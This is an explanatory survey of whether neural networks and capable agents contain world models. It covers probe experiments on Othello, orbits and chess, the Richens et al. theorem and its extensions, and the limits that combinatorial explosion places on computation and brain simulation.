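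The simplest test system is a line of positions, which the researchers call a lattice. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares it to a row of lily pads, with a frog that jumps between them and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". Starting from the first pad, both "right" and "right, right, left" take the frog to the second pad, so a network that has learned the positions should give both sequences the same label. The networks did well with two or three positions and worse as the number grew to five. The table gives the scores for five positions and for Othello. "Pretrained" networks had first learned to predict moves. The RNN, LSTM and Mamba-2 are designs that carry memory from step to step.

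| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, pretrained | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

All the pretrained networks chose a legal Othello move more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet the transformer trained on 20 million games was no better at treating identical boards the same way than one with no training on Othello, and it was worse at distinguishing between different boards.

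Vafa and colleagues found that the networks partly grouped boards by which moves were legal. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. This fits the training, since the loss depends only on predicting the next move. It also need not conflict with the earlier Othello results, because the complete board can be readable from the activations even if a network fine-tuned on 100 examples relies on other features.

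There is still some evidence that these networks can use the board on new tasks. In a further test, the networks had to learn properties of the board, such as which colour has more discs. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that question from 75 to 96 per cent, and it helped every network on all three such tasks. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, but they compared only five designs. The RNN, which had the highest D-IB on Othello, was the least accurate of the pretrained networks on all three tasks. The Othello scores also come from a narrow sample of 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves.

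### Planetary orbits

The same researchers also simulated 10 million planetary systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would be next. They encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each standing for a narrow range of values. On new systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on simple functions of this state, it generalised poorly, giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force between planet and sun, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. A light planet's mass hardly affects its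 orbit, so the force cannot be worked out from the positions alone. However, the researchers supplied two known forces from every test orbit, which left only the distance to vary.

Researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions followed. For one sample of planetary systems, it found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. When applied to a simple predictor that received the true state as input, the same method found Newton's law every time. The method can therefore find the law, although this predictor did not have to infer the state.

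Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to missing inductive biases, which here means assumptions built into the network's design and training. One missing assumption was that space is continuous. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring coordinates are no more alike than any other two, so the network has to learn from data which values are close together. The original network had learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate from its tokens had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions a network cannot compute distances, let alone forces. In smaller experiments the readout error followed

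1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of tokens and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the tokens with continuous coordinates. Errors now built up quickly in rollouts, which they countered by adding noise to the past positions during training. The resulting networks predicted orbits better than those with tokens, but still did not represent the force precisely. That required one more change, which was to show the network only the last two positions. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

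rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)²

where r is the position and a the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to work out the effect of gravity to get the rest. A linear probe could then read the force with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 for a network that saw 100 positions. The network with the longer view encoded the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse instead, with an R² of about 0.998. It was also more accurate over long horizons.

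Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. They regard only the Newtonian kind as real understanding, but the Keplerian network also has a world model of the simulated systems. Every planet in the simulations circles the same sun, so the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine its whole future. The Keplerian model is narrow, and would fail if two heavy planets disturbed each other's orbits. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the inductive-bias probe, so it is unknown whether the Newtonian network would do better on new tasks.

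### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used adversaries to search for failures in 24 transformers trained on chess games. They call a network sound if it never proposes an illegal move after any legal sequence. Their strongest adversary plays White and always picks the legal move after which the network gives the most probability to a single illegal reply.

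None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves in 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of ordinary test positions, yet the adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on 10 million random games. One of the most robust networks, trained on 16 million games between people, made an illegal move in just under 40 per cent of games. It failed in 86 per cent when each player first made 30 random legal moves, so it had seemed sounder partly because play stayed close to the games people play. Many networks also became unreliable beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest game in training, although the basic rules for moving pieces don't change as a game gets longer.

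Soundness is a strict standard, and a network can fail it even after learning most of the rules. More surprisingly, for networks trained on the larger datasets, when an attack on the probed board led to an illegal move, that move was also illegal on the board read by the probe in at least 80 per cent of cases. Training the networks to report the board as well as the next move made them hardly any sounder. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board plays little or no causal role in most of the networks. This seems to conflict with the Othello interventions. The difference may arise because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where a network may already have finished using the board, while the Othello researchers also changed earlier layers.

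### Language models and LeCun's objection

Large language models are harder to test because nobody can write down the full state of the world that their training text describes, so researchers can probe only for facts they can check. Liu and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and Tegmark showing that projecting a language model's activations onto a suitable plane reveals a map of the world. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that such models represent space linearly. In their work on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues cite other studies that found language models can infer a fact from information scattered across their training data and apply it to later tasks.

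The same paper cites contrary evidence from chemistry. Yan, Chen and Cho found in 2025 that language models give inconsistent predictions for the same molecule when its notation changes. The compression measure detects the same kind of failure in street maps, where a model gives different answers for two descriptions of one state.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the orbit test to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five planetary systems, a model received 450 positions and the true force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Within one system the force times the squared distance is constant, so trying an inverse-square law would have solved the task. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law appears throughout the text on which such models train, so they probably had difficulty recognising where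 it applied. However, the test was small and all three models date from the first half of 2025, so it is weak evidence about later models.

LeCun thinks large language models will not lead to real intelligence. In a July 2026 talk described in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He has a commercial interest in this view because he left Meta to found AMI, which builds world models and has reportedly raised $1 billion.

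The Othello and belief-state experiments count against the strongest form of his objection, that predicting symbols teaches a network only surface patterns. But these were favourable cases. A list of moves fully determines the state of an Othello board, and the network saw millions of games. Text mentions friction or balance only when somebody thought them worth writing down, and these experiments do not show how much a network can learn about them from text. The next section covers a mathematical argument that sufficiently capable agents must encode a model of their environment.

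The evidence better supports LeCun's doubt that good predictions imply a good world model, since the street-map, orbit and chess networks all predicted well and failed elsewhere. But these failures do not show that text is the problem. The orbit network learned from the positions of moving objects, which is much closer to watching the world than to reading about it, and it still did not learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues got better results with a transformer that was still trained to predict what comes next. A direct test of LeCun's claim about text would train some networks on text and others on video, give them the same small amount of additional training, and compare them on the same physical tasks.

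## Whether capable agents must contain a world model

Experiments on a trained network can show whether that network holds a world model, but not whether some other agent could be widely competent without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent could, because it can use the world itself as its model and look again whenever it needs to know something. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves the opposite for a certain class of agents. It shows that an observer who sets such an agent enough different goals can work out from its choices how its environment behaves.

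People often cite an older result, the "good regulator theorem" of Conant and Ashby (1970), for the same conclusion. According to Richens and colleagues, it proves only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of its environment must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, which would reveal nothing about the environment.

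### The premises

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the state exactly. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions, which excludes anything irreversible, such as breaking a vase.

The simplest goals require the agent to bring about one of a chosen set of states or actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a series of these in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of simple goals in it. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. Its choice depends on how likely the repair is to work, so the choice is evidence about that probability.

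The agent chooses each action deterministically from the goal and the history so far. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve, where δ is the agent's shortfall. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a shortfall of 0.25 succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works or how it learned.

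Richens and colleagues conclude that the policy alone determines an estimate of every P(s′ | s, a), with a known limit on the error. They call this set of estimates a world model.

### Recovering a probability from the agent's choices

Take a machine that is either off or on, and an agent with a green and a red button. Pressing green when the machine is off starts it with probability p. Pressing red always leaves the machine off, and pressing green when it is on does nothing. An observer wants to find p by questioning an agent that has no shortfall. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives:

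- press green first, then make ten attempts to start the machine, of which at most k succeed
- press red first, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

The first press only signals which alternative the agent is pursuing and does not count as an attempt. After that, the agent has no influence over how many attempts succeed, so it should pick the alternative that is more likely from the start. If p is 2/3, the chances are:

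| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | red |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.56 | red |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | green |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.10 | green |

As the observer raises k from 0 to 10, the agent switches from red to green at 7, the median number of successes, so the observer estimates p as 7/10. An agent without a shortfall switches at 7 only if p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The agent's first presses are the only data, so the observer never has to see the machine start.

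A shortfall makes the switching point less exact. An agent with δ = 0.3 may choose any alternative whose chance is at least 70 per cent of the better one's. At k = 6 it may press either button, because 0.44 is more than 70 per cent of 0.56, so the estimate is either 0.6 or 0.7.

In a larger environment, the observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state. After each attempt the agent must return to the state being tested, which it can always do because every state is reachable from every other.

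### The error bound

For agents that meet the premises with n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate. Making N attempts takes a goal of depth 2N + 1, so the ten attempts in the example have depth 21. The bound is largest at P = 1/2, where it gives:

| Attempts | Depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
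|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.05 |

Ten times the precision requires about a hundred times the depth. For near-optimal agents, the paper derives a faster rate, with one error term proportional to δ/√n and another to 1/n.

Even an agent with a shortfall of 0.9 must have an accurate model, because the premise covers every goal, including those where one alternative is almost certain to fail. If the machine's p is 2/3 and the agent makes 100 attempts, the chance of at most 50 successes is about 0.0004. An agent that chose this alternative would have a shortfall of more than 0.999. To avoid such choices, even a poor agent needs a rough estimate of p.

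But the agent need not know about rare events. If p were 0.001, all 100 attempts would fail about 90 per cent of the time. The agent would press green first for every k, as it would if the machine could never start. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that any agent with a limited depth or a shortfall above zero can be ignorant of some unlikely transitions. This ignorance matters if one of those transitions is disastrous.

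The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only one-step goals. At n = 1 the bound is infinite, which could mean that the proof is too weak, so Richens and colleagues examined this case separately. They proved that observing even a perfect one-step agent's choices gives no bound on any transition probability, because the agent only has to know which action is best. For example, if the goal is for the machine to be on at the next step, the agent presses green whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, because red never starts the machine.

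The researchers also tried the procedure on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's premise, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell to 0.03 for the agents with the most experience. For those with the least, it stayed near 0.16 however deep the goals were, presumably because the agents' own estimates were no better. All of these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model known to be there, but does not test whether agents built without one acquire it.

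### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the state. Random choice weakens the result. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best achievable chance, whatever p is, so a shortfall of 1/2 reveals nothing. For shortfalls below 1/2, the bound after N attempts is

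|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ). With P = 1/2, 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.25, this comes to 0.025, compared with 0.018 for a deterministic agent. At δ = 0.49 it is 0.048 compared with 0.022, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

Surprisingly, the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the state. Suppose the agent with the two buttons is blindfolded. After its first press it can press buttons at random, and sooner or later it will have made ten attempts to start the machine. It still needs to know p to choose the first button well. The result depends on the goals referring to the true state, which the agent cannot see, and having no time limit. Cifuentes points out that an agent can therefore achieve a goal without realising it, and that penalising delay might make the result false. If the goals referred only to observations,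 and every state looked the same, the agent would not need to know any transition probabilities. The blindfolded agent also could not have learned p unless someone told it which goals it had achieved.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) treats hidden states in a way that is closer to real agents' situation. In the tests, the agent bets on what it will observe after a given series of actions. Different hidden dynamics can produce identical observations, so success at these bets does not determine the transition probabilities. Success does require memory, because the agent must distinguish between histories that give the tested outcomes clearly different probabilities. This is a weaker conclusion than that the agent must model the hidden states, but the required memory resembles the belief states that researchers have found in trained transformers.

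For fully observed environments, Nayebi also considers a limit on the agent's average shortfall instead of its shortfall on every goal. For one choice of a free parameter, the average error is at most about 1.7/√N + 1.5δ̄ plus a term of order 1/N, where δ̄ is the average shortfall. The 1.5δ̄ term does not shrink as goals get deeper, because an agent can do well on average while being completely wrong about a few transitions.

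### Whether the agent uses the model

Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. The agent with the two buttons could be just the list "red up to 6, green from 7". An observer can recover p from this list, although the agent never predicts anything. The conference proceedings title the paper *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

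The researchers add that a network's activations determine its policy, so the activations must also encode the world model. This is true of the activations across many goals taken together. For any single goal, the activations only have to determine the next action, so a probe might find no probabilities in them.

One reply to the list example is that the list soon becomes impossibly long. By Cifuentes' formula, the number of goals grows as 2 to the power 2^(n|S||A|), where n is the goal depth and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Even the machine with two buttons has more than 10⁷⁷ goals at depth two. An agent that handles all of them must compute its answers from something more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate.

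But no real agent does well on every goal in so wide a range. Richens and colleagues reply that their proof uses only a small set of these goals, about n for each transition. Cifuentes reduces the requirements further by using goals that offer a choice between two sequences. In the machine example, the agent might choose between two successes in a row and a single failure, which means comparing p² with 1 − p. With p = 2/3, it picks the two successes, but if the observer requires three, it picks the failure. These two choices show that p is between 0.62 and 0.68. For deterministic agents, the error in estimates from such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

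These replies make the premise more realistic, but they also allow the agent to rely on a list of stored answers again, because a modest table can hold the answers to a few goals per transition. The theorem is therefore strong evidence for a world model in the everyday sense only if the agent also succeeds at many goals it did not practise. Networks like those trained on taxi routes, which give good directions until they encounter a detour, don't meet that condition.

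Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the theorem's goals are unnatural. The goals are stated in linear temporal logic, a formal language for sequences of events, whereas most research on learning agents uses a reward added up over time. Richens and colleagues had defended the choice, noting that researchers commonly use this logic to give agents instructions and that some existing agents can follow new goals written in it.

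Harwood and colleagues calculate that a policy optimal for a single reward function carries exactly |S| log₂|A| bits of information about the environment, assuming that all environments are equally likely beforehand. This amounts to knowing the best action in each state. For 20 states and 5 actions it is about 46 bits, although describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore know very little about its environment. This is consistent with the theorem, but it shows how much of the theorem's conclusion depends on the variety of goals.

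The goals also determine which variables the agent has to know about. If no goal mentions the machine's colour, and colour doesn't affect whether the machine starts, the agent can ignore it. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. Even a complete set of transition probabilities gives only the chance of each result of an action. It generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

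Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Randomness alone does not prevent training such an agent, because its shortfall is measured against the best possible agent, which faces the same randomness. The number of transition probabilities is a more serious obstacle. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 of them. With the same 5 actions, an environment whose state consists of 20 on/off switches has more than a million states and about 5.5 trillion transition probabilities.

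## Combinatorial explosion and the cost of full detail

Each on/off switch added to an environment doubles its number of states, so an environment with 20 switches has more than a million. This is a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows exponentially or faster as a system gains parts, choices or steps. People often cite this growth as the reason nobody can predict a complicated system in full detail, an argument that holds for some tasks but not others. It depends on which possibilities one counts and whether the task requires going through them.

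### Counting states, plans, interactions and rules

A system of n parts, each of which can be in any one of k conditions, has kⁿ joint states. An agent that chooses among b actions at each of d steps has bᵈ possible action sequences.

A system of n parts has "n choose m" possible interactions of order m, one for each way to choose m of the parts. For a fixed m, this number grows only as a power of n, so a model limited to pairs stays manageable. If the order is not limited, the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with n. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, but about 10²⁹ groups of 50.

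The number of possible rules grows fastest. A Boolean function takes n inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its truth table has 2ⁿ rows, and each row can hold either output, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. With three inputs there are 256, which are the update rules of the elementary cellular automata.

| n | States of n on/off parts | Sequences of n actions, 5 options each | Triples among n parts | Rules with n on/off inputs |
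|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 125 | 1 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 million | 120 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 1,140 | about 10^315,653 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 161,700 | about 10^(3.8 × 10²⁹) |

### The curse of dimensionality

The number of possible rules matters when a learner assumes nothing about the rule it has to find. Suppose the rule has 20 binary inputs and a binary output, and the learner has been given the correct output for every row of the table except one. Exactly two rules still fit those roughly one million examples, and they give different outputs for the missing row, so the learner has no basis for predicting it.

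Continuous variables lead to a similar problem, which the mathematician Richard Bellman named the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s. Dividing the range of each variable into ten intervals gives 10 regions for one variable, 100 for two, and 10ᵈ for d variables. A billion records could cover every region for nine variables, but at most one region in 100 billion for 20 variables. The nearest examples also get farther away as the number of variables grows. If the records are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional cube, a smaller cube that holds 1 per cent of them has to span 79 per cent of the range of every variable.

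This rules out learners that can only generalise to cases close to ones they have seen. If the quantity to be predicted is a weighted sum of the 20 variables plus a constant, 21 suitable noise-free records determine it everywhere. The world model LeWorldModel describes each image with 192 numbers. Even splitting each number's range in half gives 6 × 10⁵⁷ regions, and the training recordings can have reached almost none of them. The model still made useful predictions, because real data have structure that a learner can exploit, as the next section explains.

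### Running a system and searching it

A ring of 64 cells under the cellular automaton rule 30 has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible states. One step takes 64 lookups in a table of eight entries, so a thousand steps take 64,000. The program computes only the thousand states it visits. A large number of possible states therefore doesn't by itself make a system impossible to simulate.

Combinatorial explosion matters when a task requires covering all the possibilities, comparing them, or working backward from an observed result to the starting state that led to it. An engineer who wants to guarantee that a machine is safe from every starting state has to cover all those states somehow. Finding the best sequence of actions requires comparing sequences, which a later section on planning discusses.

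Even for these tasks, the count only measures the work of checking the possibilities one at a time. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but a person can sort it with about 250 comparisons. Rule 30 also allows a shortcut for one kind of inversion, because its formula can be solved for the left neighbour, which equals the cell's next value XOR (centre OR right). Someone who has recorded two adjacent cells for 64 steps can work out the whole starting row of the ring, cell by cell, without trying any of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ candidates.

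Comparison was the concern of Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*. The task is to find the values of n on/off variables that give the highest score. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰ combinations. A cheap alternative is to start anywhere, change one variable at a time and keep the improvements, which takes at most 300 tests per round. However, this can get stuck. In Bremermann's example with two variables, the scores are:

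| First variable | Second variable | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

From the first row, either single change makes the score worse, so the search never reaches the last row. Changing two variables at once solves this case, but with 300 variables there are 44,850 pairs to try, and larger groups may be necessary.

Bremermann hoped that combining several solutions that had stopped improving, as sexual reproduction combines genes, would let them improve again. He tried this on linear programming, which minimises a cost under linear constraints. The method came close to the solution in seconds with four variables or fewer, but stagnated with eight. Mathematicians could already solve such problems with the simplex method, which uses the problems' geometry, so the difficulty came more from his search method than from the number of possibilities.

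### Lighthill's argument against AI

The best-known early use of combinatorial explosion as an argument against AI is in a survey that the applied mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's Science Research Council. It was published with replies in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill identified the explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. As a program stores more knowledge, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively. Researchers had hoped that programs could prove theorems by searching through the consequences of a few axioms, but the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers. Lighthill also thought that a machine could learn to recognise spoken words only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits.

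According to an overview added to an online copy decades later, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics, which lasted almost a decade.

In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually used the word "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He gave the example of chess programs, where experiments had shown that choosing which lines of play to examine mattered even more than how the program scored the final positions.

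Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, according to a figure that Bremermann took from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. No computer has searched them all, but computers have played better than the best human since 1997, as AI Impacts notes in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Computers now also recognise ordinary speech. Lighthill was right that exhaustive search fails and that faster machines do not solve the problem, but the failure of exhaustive search was a poor guide to what programs could achieve by other means. He noticed that programs succeeded when they contained a lot of knowledge about their subject, and counted this against AI because people had to supply the knowledge. Programs have since learned much of this knowledge from data or by playing against themselves.

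### Physical limits on enumeration

Physics limits how much a faster computer can help with tasks that require enumeration. Bremermann conjectured that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass.

His argument starts from the fact that a computer has to represent information physically, for example by energy levels, and has to measure them to read it. A computer of mass m has at most the energy E = mc² available for this. By the uncertainty principle, in the form Bremermann used, measuring an energy to within ΔE takes a time Δt of at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant. The best use of the energy is to divide it among E/ΔE markers that hold one bit each. The computer can then read at most

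(E/ΔE) / Δt ≤ mc²/h

bits per second. For one gram this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷, which Bremermann rounded up. The limit covers all the bits that pass between the parts of the computer, so working in parallel does not get around it. He called it a conjecture because the argument leaves out some complications. Its exact value hardly matters for enumeration, because an error by a factor of 1,000 would change the number of on/off parts within reach by only ten.

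A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for 10¹⁰ years, could process about 10⁹³ bits. A system of 310 on/off parts has about 2 × 10⁹³ states, so this computer could not process even one bit for each state.

Bremermann also reports two tighter limits. W. W. Bledsoe deduced from the conjecture that reading from memory takes at least about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in any computer made of materials as dense as those on Earth, which limits machines that work one step at a time. The other limit is thermodynamic. Observing one bit at an ordinary temperature T costs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The table applies these limits to the task of listing every state of a system, at one step or bit per state:

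| Computer | Steps available | On/off parts it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations a second for a year | 3 × 10²⁵ | 84 |
| One step every 10⁻²⁰ seconds for 10¹⁰ years | 3 × 10³⁷ | 124 |
| Earth's whole mass as energy, at kT ln 2 per step and room temperature | 2 × 10⁶² | 206 |
| Bremermann's Earth-sized computer | 10⁹³ | 308 |

The largest supercomputers can now handle the first row. The last row has 224 more parts and requires about 3 × 10⁶⁷ times as much computing. Real machines operate far below the conjectured limit. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that these machines do not use atomic events to store and transmit information, and are subject to thermodynamic limits instead.

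Listing every possibility takes far more computation than selecting one. If each yes/no answer eliminates half the candidates, 310 answers are enough to select one state from 2³¹⁰. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby applied the limit to both listing and selecting. According to *Bremermann's limit*, an index page to his journal, he wrote in 1965 that nobody could physically select one item from more than 10^(10⁴⁷). This number is far larger than 10⁹³ because it comes from applying the limit to the number of answers rather than the number of candidates.

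In 1966 he concluded that "we cannot study any arbitrary relation of cylindrance higher than 270". Cylindrance is roughly the number of variables one has to consider together because no set of smaller relations would reproduce the whole. An arbitrary relation among 270 on/off variables is a table with about 2 × 10⁸¹ entries. The limit depends on the relation being arbitrary, since a relation built only from pairs of the same variables has at most 36,315 pairs to describe.

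Ashby also connected the limit with control. Under his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter. *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes* describes how Ranulph Glanville later built on this to argue that strict control easily demands more processing than Bremermann's limit allows, but finds parts of his technical argument inaccurate. The conclusion also depends on different states needing different responses, which they often don't. For example, a thermostat controls the temperature of a room containing some 10²⁷ molecules by turning the heating on or off.

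### The cost of simulating a brain

A human brain shows how the cost of a simulation depends on its level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, examined what it would take to run a software model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal workings as well as its behaviour. For each level of detail, they estimated how many items the computer would have to update, how often, and with how many arithmetic operations:

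| Level of detail | Items | Updates per second | Operations per update | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 10² | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 10³ | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10²² |
| Proteins and metabolites | 10¹⁹ quantities | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10²⁶ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ quantities | 10⁶ | 10³ | 10³⁰ |
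| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10⁴³ |
| Quantum states | up to about 10²⁶ atoms | 10¹³ to 10²⁰ | not given | not given |

The figures for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10¹⁹. Sandberg and Bostrom call all of these order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable".

The figure of 10⁴³ operations per second comes from the brain's many molecules and the simulation's very short time steps, so a brain twice as large would need about twice as many operations. This is not a combinatorial explosion, because the simulation follows one course of events, like the program that runs rule 30, and does not list the brain's possible states. The speed is about 10²⁵ times that of today's largest supercomputers. But if each operation handles about 100 bits, the simulation would process 10⁴⁵ bits per second, which is less than Bremermann's limit for a single gram of matter.

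The worm *C. elegans* shows the difference between listing a system's states and simulating it. If each of its 302 neurons were simply on or off, they would have about 8 × 10⁹⁰ joint states, close to the most that an Earth-sized computer could list. Yet simulating 302 on/off units takes almost no computing power. AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had yet produced a simulation that behaves like the worm, although researchers had known all the connections between its neurons since 1986. The number of joint states cannot be the reason. The list of connections leaves out how strong each one is and how each neuron responds, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* requires detailed modelling of electrical activity as well as a wiring diagram.

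Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain run from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second. AI Impacts credits the lowest to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1958, while the highest is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for single molecules. It would be wrong to read the whole range as uncertainty about one quantity, because the methods measure different things. Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which AI Impacts cites for many of the estimates, sorts them into four methods:

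- Mechanistic estimates count the operations needed to model the brain's parts. Multiplying the number of synapses by how often neurons fire gives 10¹² to 10¹⁷ per second.
- Functional estimates start from a task. Scaling up the computing needed to do the retina's job gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵.
- Limit estimates use physics. The brain's energy consumption and the minimum energy per bit give 10²² to 10²³.
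- Communication estimates are based on how fast signals move through the network, and give 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

By these numbers, a molecule-by-molecule simulation would perform at least 10²⁰ times as many operations as the brain's energy supply could power. Most of those operations would track the motion of individual molecules, which may not affect what the brain does.

Nobody has established how much detail is enough. In an informal poll by Sandberg and Bostrom, most experts put the requirement between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes to settle this by testing how well a model functions. AI Impacts suspects that some parts of the brain amplify molecular differences until they affect behaviour, in which case even a very detailed model could not predict what a particular brain will do. That possibility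 depends on chaos, which a later section covers.

### Quantum states

In exact quantum simulation, by contrast, the number of joint states usually does determine the computing resources needed. The state of a row of 64 cells is just 64 digits, but the state of 64 two-level quantum particles is a list of 2⁶⁴ complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each joint state. The squared magnitude of an amplitude is the probability of finding the particles in that joint state.

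A probability distribution over ordinary rows of cells would also contain 2⁶⁴ numbers, but a program can avoid storing them by simulating one random history at a time. Quantum amplitudes can cancel one another, so in general a program cannot follow quantum histories separately and add up their probabilities. Storing the full list of amplitudes at 16 bytes each takes 17 gigabytes for 30 particles, 18 million gigabytes for 50 and about 300 billion gigabytes for 64, and an operation on a single particle can change every number in the list.

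No known method lets an ordinary computer simulate every quantum system without time or memory that grows exponentially with the number of particles, though nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. A quantum computer could simulate many of these systems efficiently, because it would represent the particles with its own quantum components instead of storing the list of numbers that describes their joint state.

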